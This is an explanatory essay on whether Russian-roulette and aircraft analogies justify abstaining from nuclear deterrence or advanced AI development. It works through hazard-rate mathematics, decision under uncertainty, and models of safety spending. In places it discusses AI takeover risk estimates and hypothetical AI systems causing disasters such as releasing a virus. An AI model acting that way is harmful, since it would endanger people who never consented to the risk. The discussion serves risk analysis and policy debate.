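# Single-gamble analogies for ongoing risks, and when "don't play" follows

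## What does it mean to call an ongoing risk a gamble?

A single-gamble analogy compares a danger that people live with for a long time to one bet with fixed odds, which someone either takes or declines. The best-known version is Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger with the gun to their head, with a one in six chance of dying. Another is a flight on an aircraft that may crash. Writers have used such comparisons for nuclear deterrence and, more recently, for the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The comparisons suggest that nobody should take part in the risky activity at all. That conclusion is hard to dispute for roulette, but it may or may not carry over to a danger that lasts for decades, involves many governments or companies, and grows or shrinks with what they do.

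### The analogies in use

The nuclear version is older. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*, a winter 1985 article in an engineering society's magazine, Martin Hellman wrote that the world was playing "nuclear roulette", which he defined as "a version of Russian roulette in which the entire world is at stake". He counted every small war, every threat of force and every day on which a missile or computer could fail as a separate pull of the trigger, and argued that enough pulls make disaster certain. In a later book chapter, *Nuclear War*, he described deterrence as a bet that states will never do what they are always ready to do.

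Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, is the most prominent person to compare AI development to Russian roulette. At a media briefing in April 2024, he objected to a status quo in which private companies play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to allow companies to play roulette with everyone on earth, as quoted by Bove (2026) in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. A 2023 article by Hunt and Yampolskiy in the magazine *Nautilus* made a stronger claim in its title, "Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette", where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds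 human abilities. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites both Russell and this article as examples of a misplaced comparison. He prefers the comparison to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal disease.

In a *New York Times* essay of March 2023, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They took the figure from a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, in which half the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of some similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Those respondents were estimating a danger from future AI systems in general, whereas passengers want to know about the particular aircraft they are boarding. On the day the essay appeared,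 Harris and Raskin's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, released a talk called *The AI Dilemma* (2023) and introduced it with the words "We only get one shot".

Russell also used an aircraft analogy in September 2023, when he asked an audience whether they would board a plane that no one had ever tested. He added that "even sandwiches" are more regulated than AI systems (Fortune, 2023). People inside the companies have since adopted the language of gambling. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

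### What the comparisons are for

Most of these speakers want something other than a flat "don't play". Russell used the untested plane to argue for regulation. Harari and colleagues asked for AI to move at whatever speed "enables us to get this right". A passenger who won't board today may board next month, after engineers have repaired and tested the aircraft, so the plane analogy suits an argument for delay and inspection better than one for abstention. Even Hellman, who wrote that the only way to survive Russian roulette is to stop playing, did not expect to end nuclear risk in one act. Writing for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, he proposed finding ways to halve the threat and then to keep halving it.

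An analogy of this kind can convey scale. Hellman pointed out in *Rethinking National Security* that a yearly risk of one in 500, which sounds remote, adds up over the roughly 80-year life of a child born today to nearly one in six, the risk in Russian roulette. The differences between deterrence and a revolver hardly matter for this purpose, as long as the number is right.

Russell raises a different objection with the phrase "for private gain". The roulette player endangers himself, while the companies Russell accuses endanger people who never agreed to the risk. That objection would still matter somewhat if the odds were one in six thousand.

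The third use concerns the burden of proof. After their aircraft analogy, Harari and colleagues noted that drug companies cannot sell a medicine before rigorous safety checks, and the Center for Humane Technology wanted to put the burden on the makers of AI rather than on citizens. In the same way, an airline has to show that its plane is safe before passengers board. Hellman used the burden of proof against defenders of existing policy. He complained in 2008 that they kept rejecting changes to the American nuclear posture as too risky, although he could find no study that estimated how often deterrence fails. He asked how anyone could call the alternatives too risky without knowing that baseline. His argument puts the burden on those who want to carry on as before, whereas the drug example puts it on those who want to introduce something new. So an appeal to the burden of proof does not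 settle which option should be called a gamble.

All three uses can work even when the comparison is quite inaccurate. The comparison has to be much more accurate when somebody argues directly from the gamble to a decision, for example "nobody would pull the trigger at one in six, the risk of this undertaking is about one in six, therefore we should stop." That inference holds only if the undertaking resembles Russian roulette in the respects that make refusing to play the right choice.

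### Six assumptions of a single gamble

An ongoing risk can be compared with roulette in six respects. Roulette has one chooser and one moment of choice. The odds are known, and the player cannot change them. He learns nothing before the outcome, and he is safe if he declines to play.

A Russian roulette player decides alone whether to play, but an ongoing risk can depend on many people's choices and continue after one of them stops. Hellman's chapter on nuclear war counts hundreds of thousands of people with some responsibility for the weapons, besides the parties to about forty regional conflicts then under way, any of which might escalate. On AI, Bove reports that Russell believes the heads of the main companies each want to "disarm" but cannot do so unilaterally, because competitors would take their place and investors would remove them.

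An ongoing process also need not contain a single moment of decision. Bostrom concedes in a note that there may be no particular point when anyone launches superintelligence, only a series of advances and deployments that gradually become part of the economy. He still models a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see and he expects them to apply in messier cases too.

The odds in Russian roulette can be worked out by counting the revolver's chambers, but participants in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave very different odds of nuclear war. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects several of their estimates. Douglas Dillon, one of President Kennedy's advisers, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the risk at one in 100. Kennedy reportedly said "somewhere between one out of three and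 even". Hellman, after studying the record, settles on more than 10%. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) raised the same difficulty against the aircraft essay the day after it appeared, writing that estimates of flight safety rest on physics and data, while estimates of an AI apocalypse are "just made-up numbers". This is a fair objection to the precision of the 10% figure, but it offers little reassurance, since few passengers would feel safer if they learned that the engineers had no way to work out the risk.

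The odds may also depend on what people do. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). The odds would be different if developers took more care, but Christiano called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

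A player who spins the revolver's cylinder afresh each time learns nothing about the next pull from surviving the last one. Real systems fail in smaller ways first, and people can learn from those failures. By Hellman's count, the United States recorded 3,703 low-level false alerts of attack between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980. Each was a danger, but also evidence about how warning systems go wrong. Such evidence may not come early enough. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. If he is right that the answers will come too late, AI resembles the revolver in that we can't learn what we need from earlier rounds.

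Last, a player of Russian roulette can end the risk by putting the revolver down, but a company that stops building AI is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Similarly, Bostrom's patient still has heart disease after declining the operation.

A risk can break one of the analogy's assumptions without being any more acceptable. Unknown odds can turn out worse than one in six, and a second player with a second gun adds to the danger. But someone who still recommends refusal has to argue for it from the features of the actual case instead of relying on the analogy.

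### Odds, losses and plans

A few standard concepts make that reasoning easier, and a bet for money shows the simplest of them. Suppose a person who owns $100 can take a bet at the revolver's odds, winning $30 with a probability of five in six and losing the whole $100 with a probability of one in six. The expected value of a bet is the sum of its gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability:

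5/6 × $30 − 1/6 × $100 ≈ +$8.33

By that measure the bet is worth taking. Expected utility replaces the money with a number for how much each outcome matters to the person. A textbook choice is the square root of wealth, which makes an extra dollar count for more to a poor person than to a rich one. Declining then scores √100 = 10, while accepting scores 5/6 × √130 + 1/6 × √0, or about 9.5, so by this measure the person should decline.

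A person who loses the $100 has nothing left and cannot bet again, a consequence that neither sum includes. Ruin is a loss after which no further choices are possible. Hellman's 1985 article shows it in a diagram with two conditions, armed defence and global war. Before nuclear weapons, the arrows ran both ways, since the world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. Once nuclear weapons exist, the arrow out of war disappears, and global war becomes what mathematicians call an "absorbing state", which a process can enter but never leave. Hellman assumed, without claiming to have proved it, that nobody would recover from a nuclear war, because good engineering practice demands worst-case assumptions where lives are at stake.

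The hazard rate of an ongoing risk is the chance of disaster in a given period, provided it has not happened before. The cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at least once over the whole time. With a constant hazard rate *h* per year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At Hellman's rate of one in 500 per year, the cumulative risk over 80 years is 14.8%, compared with 16.7% for one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette.

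A hazard of 2% a year comes even closer, with a cumulative risk of 16.6% after nine years. But someone facing those nine years has choices that the roulette player lacks. If they leave after three years, their cumulative risk is 5.9%. If they stay but reduce the hazard to 1% a year from the fourth year on, their cumulative risk over the nine years is 11.4%. Two decisions can therefore carry the same cumulative risk and still be quite different.

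Choosing an act is different from choosing a policy, which is a plan that specifies what to do at each point given what people have learned by then. Suppose a project brings a gain of 100 if it succeeds and a loss of 300 if it fails, with a 30% chance of failure. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, and refusing has a value of zero, so refusing is the better act. Now suppose there is a free test that catches nine out of ten faulty projects and passes every sound one. The policy "test, and go ahead only after a pass" ends in failure 3% of the time, and its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.03 × 300 = 61.

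If the loss from failure exceeds about 2,330, refusing is again the better choice, and someone who regards failure as ruin may well put the loss higher than that. Bostrom also shifts from evaluating acts to evaluating policies when he adds safety tests to his model of superintelligence. He then looks for the best rule rather than the best launch date. The rule is to launch when the evidence is favourable enough and otherwise delay.

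### State risk and step risk

*State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, describes another distinction, which it says appears to originate in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. The entry's example is asteroids. Unless somebody can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest case.

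State, transition and step risks call for different advice. In an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, Andy Fitch said that state risks need to be dealt with as fast as possible, while transition risks need careful, sustainable management. According to the forum entry, there is no general presumption for or against delay with step risks. Postponing a step improves safety only if somebody uses the time to make it less dangerous.

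The word "roulette" covers both kinds. Hellman's nuclear roulette is a state risk, in which the world pulls the trigger again each day it relies on deterrence. Russell's companies are heading for a transition, and their risk looks more like a single pull, at least if the transition is as distinct as the word implies. To stop playing in a state risk, the world has to leave the condition, which may itself be a dangerous step. Refusing a step leaves everyone in the present condition, with whatever hazard rate that has. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of building it, though the guide disputes some of his conclusions.

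## What changes when the odds are unknown and partly under our control?

Ranking the risk of building advanced AI above the risks of the world without it, as Bostrom did, requires at least a rough estimate of each, and neither estimate can come from counting the chambers of a revolver. Decision theorists call a choice a decision under risk when the chooser knows the probabilities, and a decision under uncertainty when the chooser does not. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel decides under risk, while an explorer entering an unfamiliar jungle decides under uncertainty, because she knows about the tigers and snakes but can only guess how likely they are to attack. The jungle probably also holds dangerous species that nobody has heard of. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, warned against analysing new technologies as if they belonged in the casino when they have more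 in common with the jungle. He called this habit the "tuxedo syndrome" and later renamed it the tuxedo fallacy.

He mainly disputes the assumption that the odds are known. A new technology has no accident record, so analysts often calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the individual failures that would cause it. Suppose an accident requires two safety valves to fail in the same year, and each has a one in 500 chance of failing that year. Multiplying gives one in 250,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If one careless technician maintains both valves, the true probability could be far closer to one in 500.

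Experts can also be wrong. Hansson imagines a group of experts who put the chance that a new medical microbe turns virulent at one in 100 million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that their analysis is mistaken, and the true probability would then be one in a hundred, the overall probability is about one in 100,000. That is a thousand times their figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

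Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former trader, objects that gambling analogies leave out risks from outside the game. He uses the term "ludic fallacy" (from the Latin for games) for the belief that uncertainty in life resembles uncertainty in games. His example in *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd* is a casino that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance. Its worst losses and near misses had nothing to do with gambling. A tiger maimed the star of its main show, which cost the casino about $100 million. An injured contractor tried to dynamite the building, and an employee hid tax forms under his desk for years. Taleb estimates that such events outweighed the gambling risks by close to 1,000 to one. That figure is rough, covers a single casino and includes disasters that did not happen, but managers who calculated the odds at every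 table perfectly could still have missed most of the casino's risk.

Leonard Savage's 1954 book gave the standard justification for using expected utility when nobody has objective probabilities. Yet he called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a "small world", according to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017). A small world is one in which people can think through in advance everything they might learn. Savage summed up this kind of advance planning with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", in a passage his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

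Binmore explains why the limit matters. Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but they don't require her beliefs to be accurate. On Binmore's reading, she starts from gut feelings, imagines each thing she might discover, asks what she would then believe, and adjusts her answers until they fit together. After that, applying Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is routine calculation. In a large world she can never finish this preparation, and an event she had not considered may force her to rethink the problem from the start. Similarly, nobody can write a policy for an ongoing risk that specifies what to do after every possible discovery, so a sensible policy has to allow for revision.

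### The Bayesian reply

People still have to decide when the odds are unknown. For the project that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 300 if it fails, going ahead beats refusing only when the chance of failure is below 25%. (For any gain *G* and loss *L*, the break-even point is *G*/(*G* + *L*).) Someone who weighs the outcomes this way and refuses is acting as if the chance of failure were above 25%, even if they insist that nobody can know it. Bayesians accept this and treat a probability as a degree of belief, which others can infer from the bets a person takes. They can add that the decision needs a less precise estimate than critics suppose, since going ahead is better whether the chance of failure is 3% or 12%.

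One of Taleb's own examples fits this reply quite well. He tells two characters that a fair coin has landed heads 99 times in a row and asks for the chance of tails on the next throw. Dr. John, an engineer turned actuary, answers one half. Fat Tony, a street-smart dealmaker, answers no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded. A Bayesian would side with Tony. Even if she first believed that only one coin in a million has two heads, after 99 heads in a row she would put the odds that this is such a coin at more than 10²³ to one. Dr. John went wrong by treating the coin's fairness as certain, and a Bayesian who gave loaded coins zero probability would make the same mistake.

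Possibilities that nobody has thought of are harder to allow for. *Grappling with Ignorance* (Roy and Zeckhauser, 2015) uses "ignorance" for situations in which people cannot identify the important outcomes, and gives the collapse of the Soviet Union as an example. Roy and Zeckhauser still recommend a version of the usual calculation: estimate how likely a major surprise is, multiply by how much such surprises tend to matter, and take precautions if the product is large. They admit that the likelihood is extremely difficult to estimate because such events are usually unique.

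Hansson offers some informal criteria instead. An unknown danger deserves attention only if one option is much more uncertain than the alternative. The case is stronger if the option is new in kind, if its effects have no limit in space or time, or if it disturbs a complex system that may not recover. By these standards, it is reasonable to oppose releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would replace the common one, even after biologists have answered every specific worry. The possibility that a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to nuclear war is not a reasonable ground for opposing the bridge.

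Hansson also recalls a 1969 letter in *Nature* warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might convert all the water on earth and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but researchers would never have found that out if they had heeded the warning. Not knowing the odds therefore cannot justify refusal without some further reason to think that going ahead is more dangerous than refusing.

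Some decision theorists let people use a range of probabilities when no single figure seems right. Two people who agree about everything that is known can then still disagree about whether to play, because they use different rules for choosing. Suppose the chance of failure lies somewhere between 5% and 40%, and the break-even point is still 25%. The most popular rule, Binmore reports, is to judge each option by its least favourable probability, which here means refusing. Binmore proposes using a weighted average of the two ends instead. With equal weights the average is 22.5%, just low enough to go ahead.

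### A choice between policies

So far the odds have been unknown but fixed. Now suppose an expert puts the risk of some project at 10%. She may believe that a careful policy would bring the risk to 2% and a careless one to 18%, and that the developers are equally likely to follow either:

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 18% = 10%

Suppose too that the benefits would justify a risk of up to 5%. The developers face a risk of 2% or 18%, depending on what they do, so they should go ahead only if they can keep to the careful policy. The expert's 10% is partly a forecast of their behaviour, and someone who treats it like the odds on a revolver will refuse even when the developers could proceed carefully. Hansson makes the general point that the risks of a single technology can differ drastically between organisations with different attitudes to safety.

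The same 10% could also be the average of two equally likely cases, a 2% risk if the technology is easy to make safe and an 18% risk if it is hard, whatever the developers do. The developers then can't lower the risk by being careful, and can only try to find out which case they are in. So a quoted risk is of little use for a decision until its author says which precautions it assumes. Christiano's "coin flip", for example, explicitly assumed hasty development.

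The 2% also has to be the effect of taking care. If careful firms have had fewer accidents because they choose easier projects, a firm with a hard project will not get its risk down to 2% by copying their procedures. Feeling in control does not lower the risk either. The developers can choose the careful policy, but a member of the public who has no influence over them faces 10%, and may reasonably want the project stopped unless someone can hold the developers to that policy.

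### How much safety to buy

Care costs money and time, so the developers also need to know how much of it to take. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave economists the standard model in 1972. Insurance pays out after a loss and leaves its probability alone, whereas what they called self-protection means spending something "to change the probabilities for the better", in the words of McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser. Let *e* be the amount spent, *p*(*e*) the probability of disaster after spending it, and *L* the loss if disaster happens. In the simplest version, a person chooses *e* to minimise

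*p*(*e*)*L* + *e*

which is the expected loss plus the cost of prevention. The minimum comes where −*p*′(*e*)*L* = 1, that is, where the last unit spent saves exactly one unit of expected loss. Before that point another unit saves more than it costs, and beyond it less.

For example, suppose the loss is 1,000 and its probability is 10% divided by (1 + *e*), where *e* is the amount spent on precautions. With no precautions, the expected loss is 100. The best amount to spend is 9, which cuts the probability to 1% and the expected loss to 10, for a total cost of 19. If the activity brings benefits worth 50, refusing it is better than going ahead without precautions but worse than going ahead and spending 9. If the benefits are worth only 15, refusing is still best. The benefits therefore have to be compared with the lowest achievable total cost, rather than with the expected loss at the original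 10%.

This version treats every unit of money as equally important. *The impact of health insurance on self-protection of Chinese rural residents* contains the fuller model, which replaces money with utility. For a person with wealth *W*, the aim is to maximise

[1 − *p*(*e*)]*U*(*W* − *e*) + *p*(*e*)*U*(*W* − *L* − *e*)

Prevention makes the worst outcome a little worse, because someone who suffers the loss anyway has also paid for the precautions. A very cautious person may therefore spend less on prevention than a bolder one.

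In 1977, Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with goods that have a market price, and that there was no similar theory for irreplaceable ones. A calculation about human survival therefore needs another source for its value of *L*.

### Jones on AI spending

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it from the value that American government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI in any case, so refusal is not among his options. (In a 2024 paper he had asked how much extinction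 risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.)

Jones's baseline case assumes a single 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That share falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people give modest weight to future generations. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

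These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, yet he values removing the entire avoidable half of the risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The discrepancy seems to arise because his equation measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the optimal spending is zero.

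With the units corrected and everything else unchanged, some spending is worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. His main conclusion could therefore be right for people who share the researchers' estimates, but it doesn't follow from the cautious 1% he started with. The result also depends heavily on how much safety a given sum would buy, and nobody has good evidence on that.

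### The doomed climber

In Ehrlich and Becker's model, spending on prevention doesn't change the size of the loss. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, consider safety measures that make the loss bigger. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

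Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has the same structure. A serious safety failure is certain to happen eventually. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Since nobody should do what they expect to make things worse, nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't extend the argument to sterilised surgical instruments or locked front doors, which don't help anything become more dangerous.

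The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose a safety measure raises the loss from a failure from 100 to 150. If failure is certain with or without the measure, the expected loss also rises from 100 to 150. But if the measure cuts the chance of failure from certainty to one in two, the expected loss falls to 75. Leaving aside its cost, a safety measure is worth having whenever it reduces the probability of failure by a larger factor than it increases the loss.

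Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the premise optimists, and give three reasons for doubting them. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety takes ever finer control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if AI strengthens protection and harm equally, harm will sometimes outpace protection by chance. These are good reasons to expect failure, though they don't make it certain. A small chance of avoiding it justifies only a small increase in the loss. For example, a measure that reduces the chance of failure from 100% to 95% is not worth having if it increases the loss by more than about 5%.

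Another reply is that later failures count too. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that AI is similar, because later AI disasters are not certain and a small early one might prompt precautions against them.

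That answer makes the benefit of an early failure depend on what people do afterwards. A climber who breaks an ankle at four feet and gives up climbing is better off without the chalk. If she resumes climbing a month later and heads for the same fatal height, the fall has only injured her. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the argument against chalk applies again to each new climb. But repeating the argument does not show that withholding chalk ever stops her from reaching that height, and if it never does, the early falls only add harm.

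Others would accept that failure is coming and try to reduce the harm, with a net under the climber or limits on the damage an AI system can do. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures like these, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to release. But they doubt that such measures would be reliable enough against the worst disasters, and add that the measures may also delay failure until AI is more powerful. They concede, however, that a climber with handles fixed to the rock may climb higher and still expect to come to less harm, because the handles make a fall less likely and she can grab them if she does fall. Many proposed safeguards for AI could work like handles, and the argument gives no reason to oppose those.

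Whether people take more risks when they feel protected is partly an empirical question. *Long-Acting Lipid-Lowering Injectables and Behavioral Moral Hazard* (2026), a review about cholesterol drugs, mentions a similar worry that people taking medicine to prevent HIV would become less careful, and describes the findings as mixed. AI companies might respond more strongly than patients, because a safer product is easier to sell and fund.

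Even then, the onlooker has options besides withholding the chalk. The onlooker could persuade the climber to come down, and Cappelen and colleagues list comparable measures for AI, such as bans on some research and restrictions on hardware, among the possible consequences of their argument. The onlooker could also hand over the chalk on condition that the climber stops at ten feet. Better grip can then make a fall less likely without making it worse, provided she keeps to the limit when other climbers are overtaking her.

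## Does a small risk taken repeatedly make disaster certain?

A climber with a one in 500 chance of falling on each climb will probably get through a season without falling, but probably not a thousand climbs. Hellman applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence and went further, arguing that however small the yearly risk becomes, war will eventually come unless the risk disappears. If he is right, reducing an ongoing risk only delays disaster, and people who want to survive have to stop taking the risk.

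### More chambers in the gun

Hellman begins with a player who calls coin tosses until he gets one wrong, at which point someone shoots him. His chance of surviving thirty tosses is about one in a billion. The coin is equivalent to a revolver with two chambers. With six chambers the player lives three times as long on average, and with 600 chambers a hundred times longer again. If he fires the 600-chambered gun at himself once a day, he has a 5% chance of dying in the first month and about a 5% chance of being alive after five years. The extra chambers delay his death without preventing it. (Taleb and colleagues rest a broader argument about ruin on similar arithmetic.)

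Hellman's comparison between a lifetime at one in 500 a year and one round of Russian roulette is roughly right, though the cumulative risk takes 91 years rather than 80 to reach one in six. Adding up the yearly risks slightly overstates the total, because a later year's risk matters only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The error grows with the total. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for Hellman's course, notes that 1% a year for a century comes to 100% by addition but only about 63% by the correct formula.

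That 63% also weakens Hellman's early claim that a century of small risks makes nuclear war "virtually inevitable". In his later chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he estimates the risk at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. The cumulative risk over a century is 95% at 3% a year, which fits his phrase, but 28% at a third of a percent a year.

Over an unlimited time, though, Hellman is right about any constant hazard rate. The chance of survival, (1 − *h*)ⁿ, falls below any positive number if *n* is large enough. But in 1985 he made a stronger claim, which is false. He wrote that war was inevitable so long as its probability "stays bigger than zero", and that it did not matter "whether the probability varies with time".

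### Three kinds of revolver

Hellman's player spins the cylinder before every trigger pull, so each pull carries the same one in six risk. If he spins it only once, the risk rises with each pull he survives, from one in six to one in five and so on, until the sixth pull is certain to kill him. His chance of being alive after three pulls is 58% with fresh spins and 50% without them. After five pulls, it is 40% and 17%. The first pull is equally dangerous in both games, so no one can tell from today's risk alone which game they are playing.

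A revolver cylinder spun before every trigger pull is a reasonable model for accidents that strike at random. A cylinder spun only once, at the start, suits dangers that build up, such as walking in the dark towards a cliff edge that is equally likely to be at any of the next six steps.

Now suppose that someone adds empty chambers between pulls, so that the risk falls each time but never reaches zero. Whether the player eventually dies depends on how quickly the chambers are added. If *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the hazard rates in successive periods, the chance of surviving the first *n* periods is the product

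(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

When every hazard rate is below 1, this product stays above some positive number forever if and only if the hazard rates add up to a finite number.

The first half of the proof uses the fact that 1 − *h* is never larger than e⁻ʰ. The chance of survival is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it shrinks to zero if that sum grows without limit. The second half uses the fact that the chance of disaster over any stretch of time is at most the sum of the hazards in it. If the hazards have a finite sum, then after some point the remaining ones add up to less than one half, and the chance of surviving for ever from then on is better than even. The chance of reaching that point is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive, and so is the overall chance of surviving for ever.

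### Garwin's example

The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing in Diplomatic Courier in September 2022, quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin supposed that the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and that each year people reduce it to 80% of what it was the year before. The yearly risks are then 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, and their sum is

1% / (1 − 0.8) = 5%

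The exact cumulative risk for all time is slightly lower, at 4.9%. In the revolver analogy, the gun has 100 chambers in the first year, 125 in the second and about 156 in the third. It can fire in any year but probably never will. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total for all time would be just under 2%. Nye reports that advocates of abolition argue that even then the risk would never reach zero, which is true of each year's risk.

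Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues worked out the general case, with any starting probability and any yearly reduction, in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 1989). They proved that if the probability of war falls by a constant proportion each year, the probability that war ever happens stays below 1, whatever the starting point. They also stressed how much the rate of reduction matters. The table applies their model to Hellman's range of estimates and gives the chance that war ever happens.

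| Risk in the first year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 1% a year | Never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 28% | 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 3% | 14% | 45% | 95% | 100% |

A world where the annual risk of disaster starts at 3% and falls by 20% a year is safer in the long run than one where it starts at a third of a percent and falls by 1% a year.

Avenhaus and colleagues found that war becomes certain again if the proportional reduction in risk itself shrinks at a constant rate. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 20% in the first year, 16% in the second, 12.8% in the third and so on, it levels off at about 0.35% a year. Progress could easily slow in this way, since governments are likely to take the cheap and popular precautions first.

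Garwin's assumption is very demanding over long periods. After about 62 years of 20% annual reductions, the yearly risk of nuclear war would be one in 100 million, Hellman's figure for an asteroid strike large enough to cause extinction. But most of the benefit comes early. About nine-tenths of Garwin's 5% total risk falls in the first ten years. If the yearly risk then stayed at its tenth-year level of 0.13%, the following 90 years would add roughly another 11 percentage points.

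### How much "certain" matters

If the gun gains exactly 100 chambers a year, the yearly risk is 1%, then half of 1%, then a third of 1%, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the gun is certain to fire eventually. But the cumulative risk over the first century is 5.1%, almost the same as Garwin's, and it does not reach 50% for nearly 10³⁰ years. Someone planning for the next hundred years therefore has no reason to care which gun they face.

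Nye's article exaggerates how quickly a repeated risk approaches certainty in a more ordinary case. Nye writes that a 1% chance of nuclear war every 40 years becomes 99% after 8,000 years, and adds that people may have more pressing concerns than nuclear war by then. The chance after 8,000 years is actually 87%, and it takes about 18,300 years to reach 99%.

Hellman's own proposals do not fit his claim of inevitability well either. His 1985 article added a third condition to his diagram, a "world beyond war" that humanity would never leave. Suppose that each year brings a 1% chance of nuclear war and a 4% chance of entering this permanent peace. The chance that war comes first is one in five, even though the annual risk stays the same until peace arrives. By 2022 Hellman had replaced permanent peace with a condition called "Acceptable Risk", which he wanted to reach step by step. A small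 constant risk would still lead to war eventually, so this goal makes sense only if we care about the risk over a limited period. His 2022 statement that nuclear war is inevitable "on our current path" is much easier to defend than the 1985 version.

Disaster in these calculations means at least one nuclear war, which would not necessarily end humanity. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in every credible scenario some people survive to repopulate the earth. If he is right, a very long future may contain several nuclear wars.

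### Will the risk fall?

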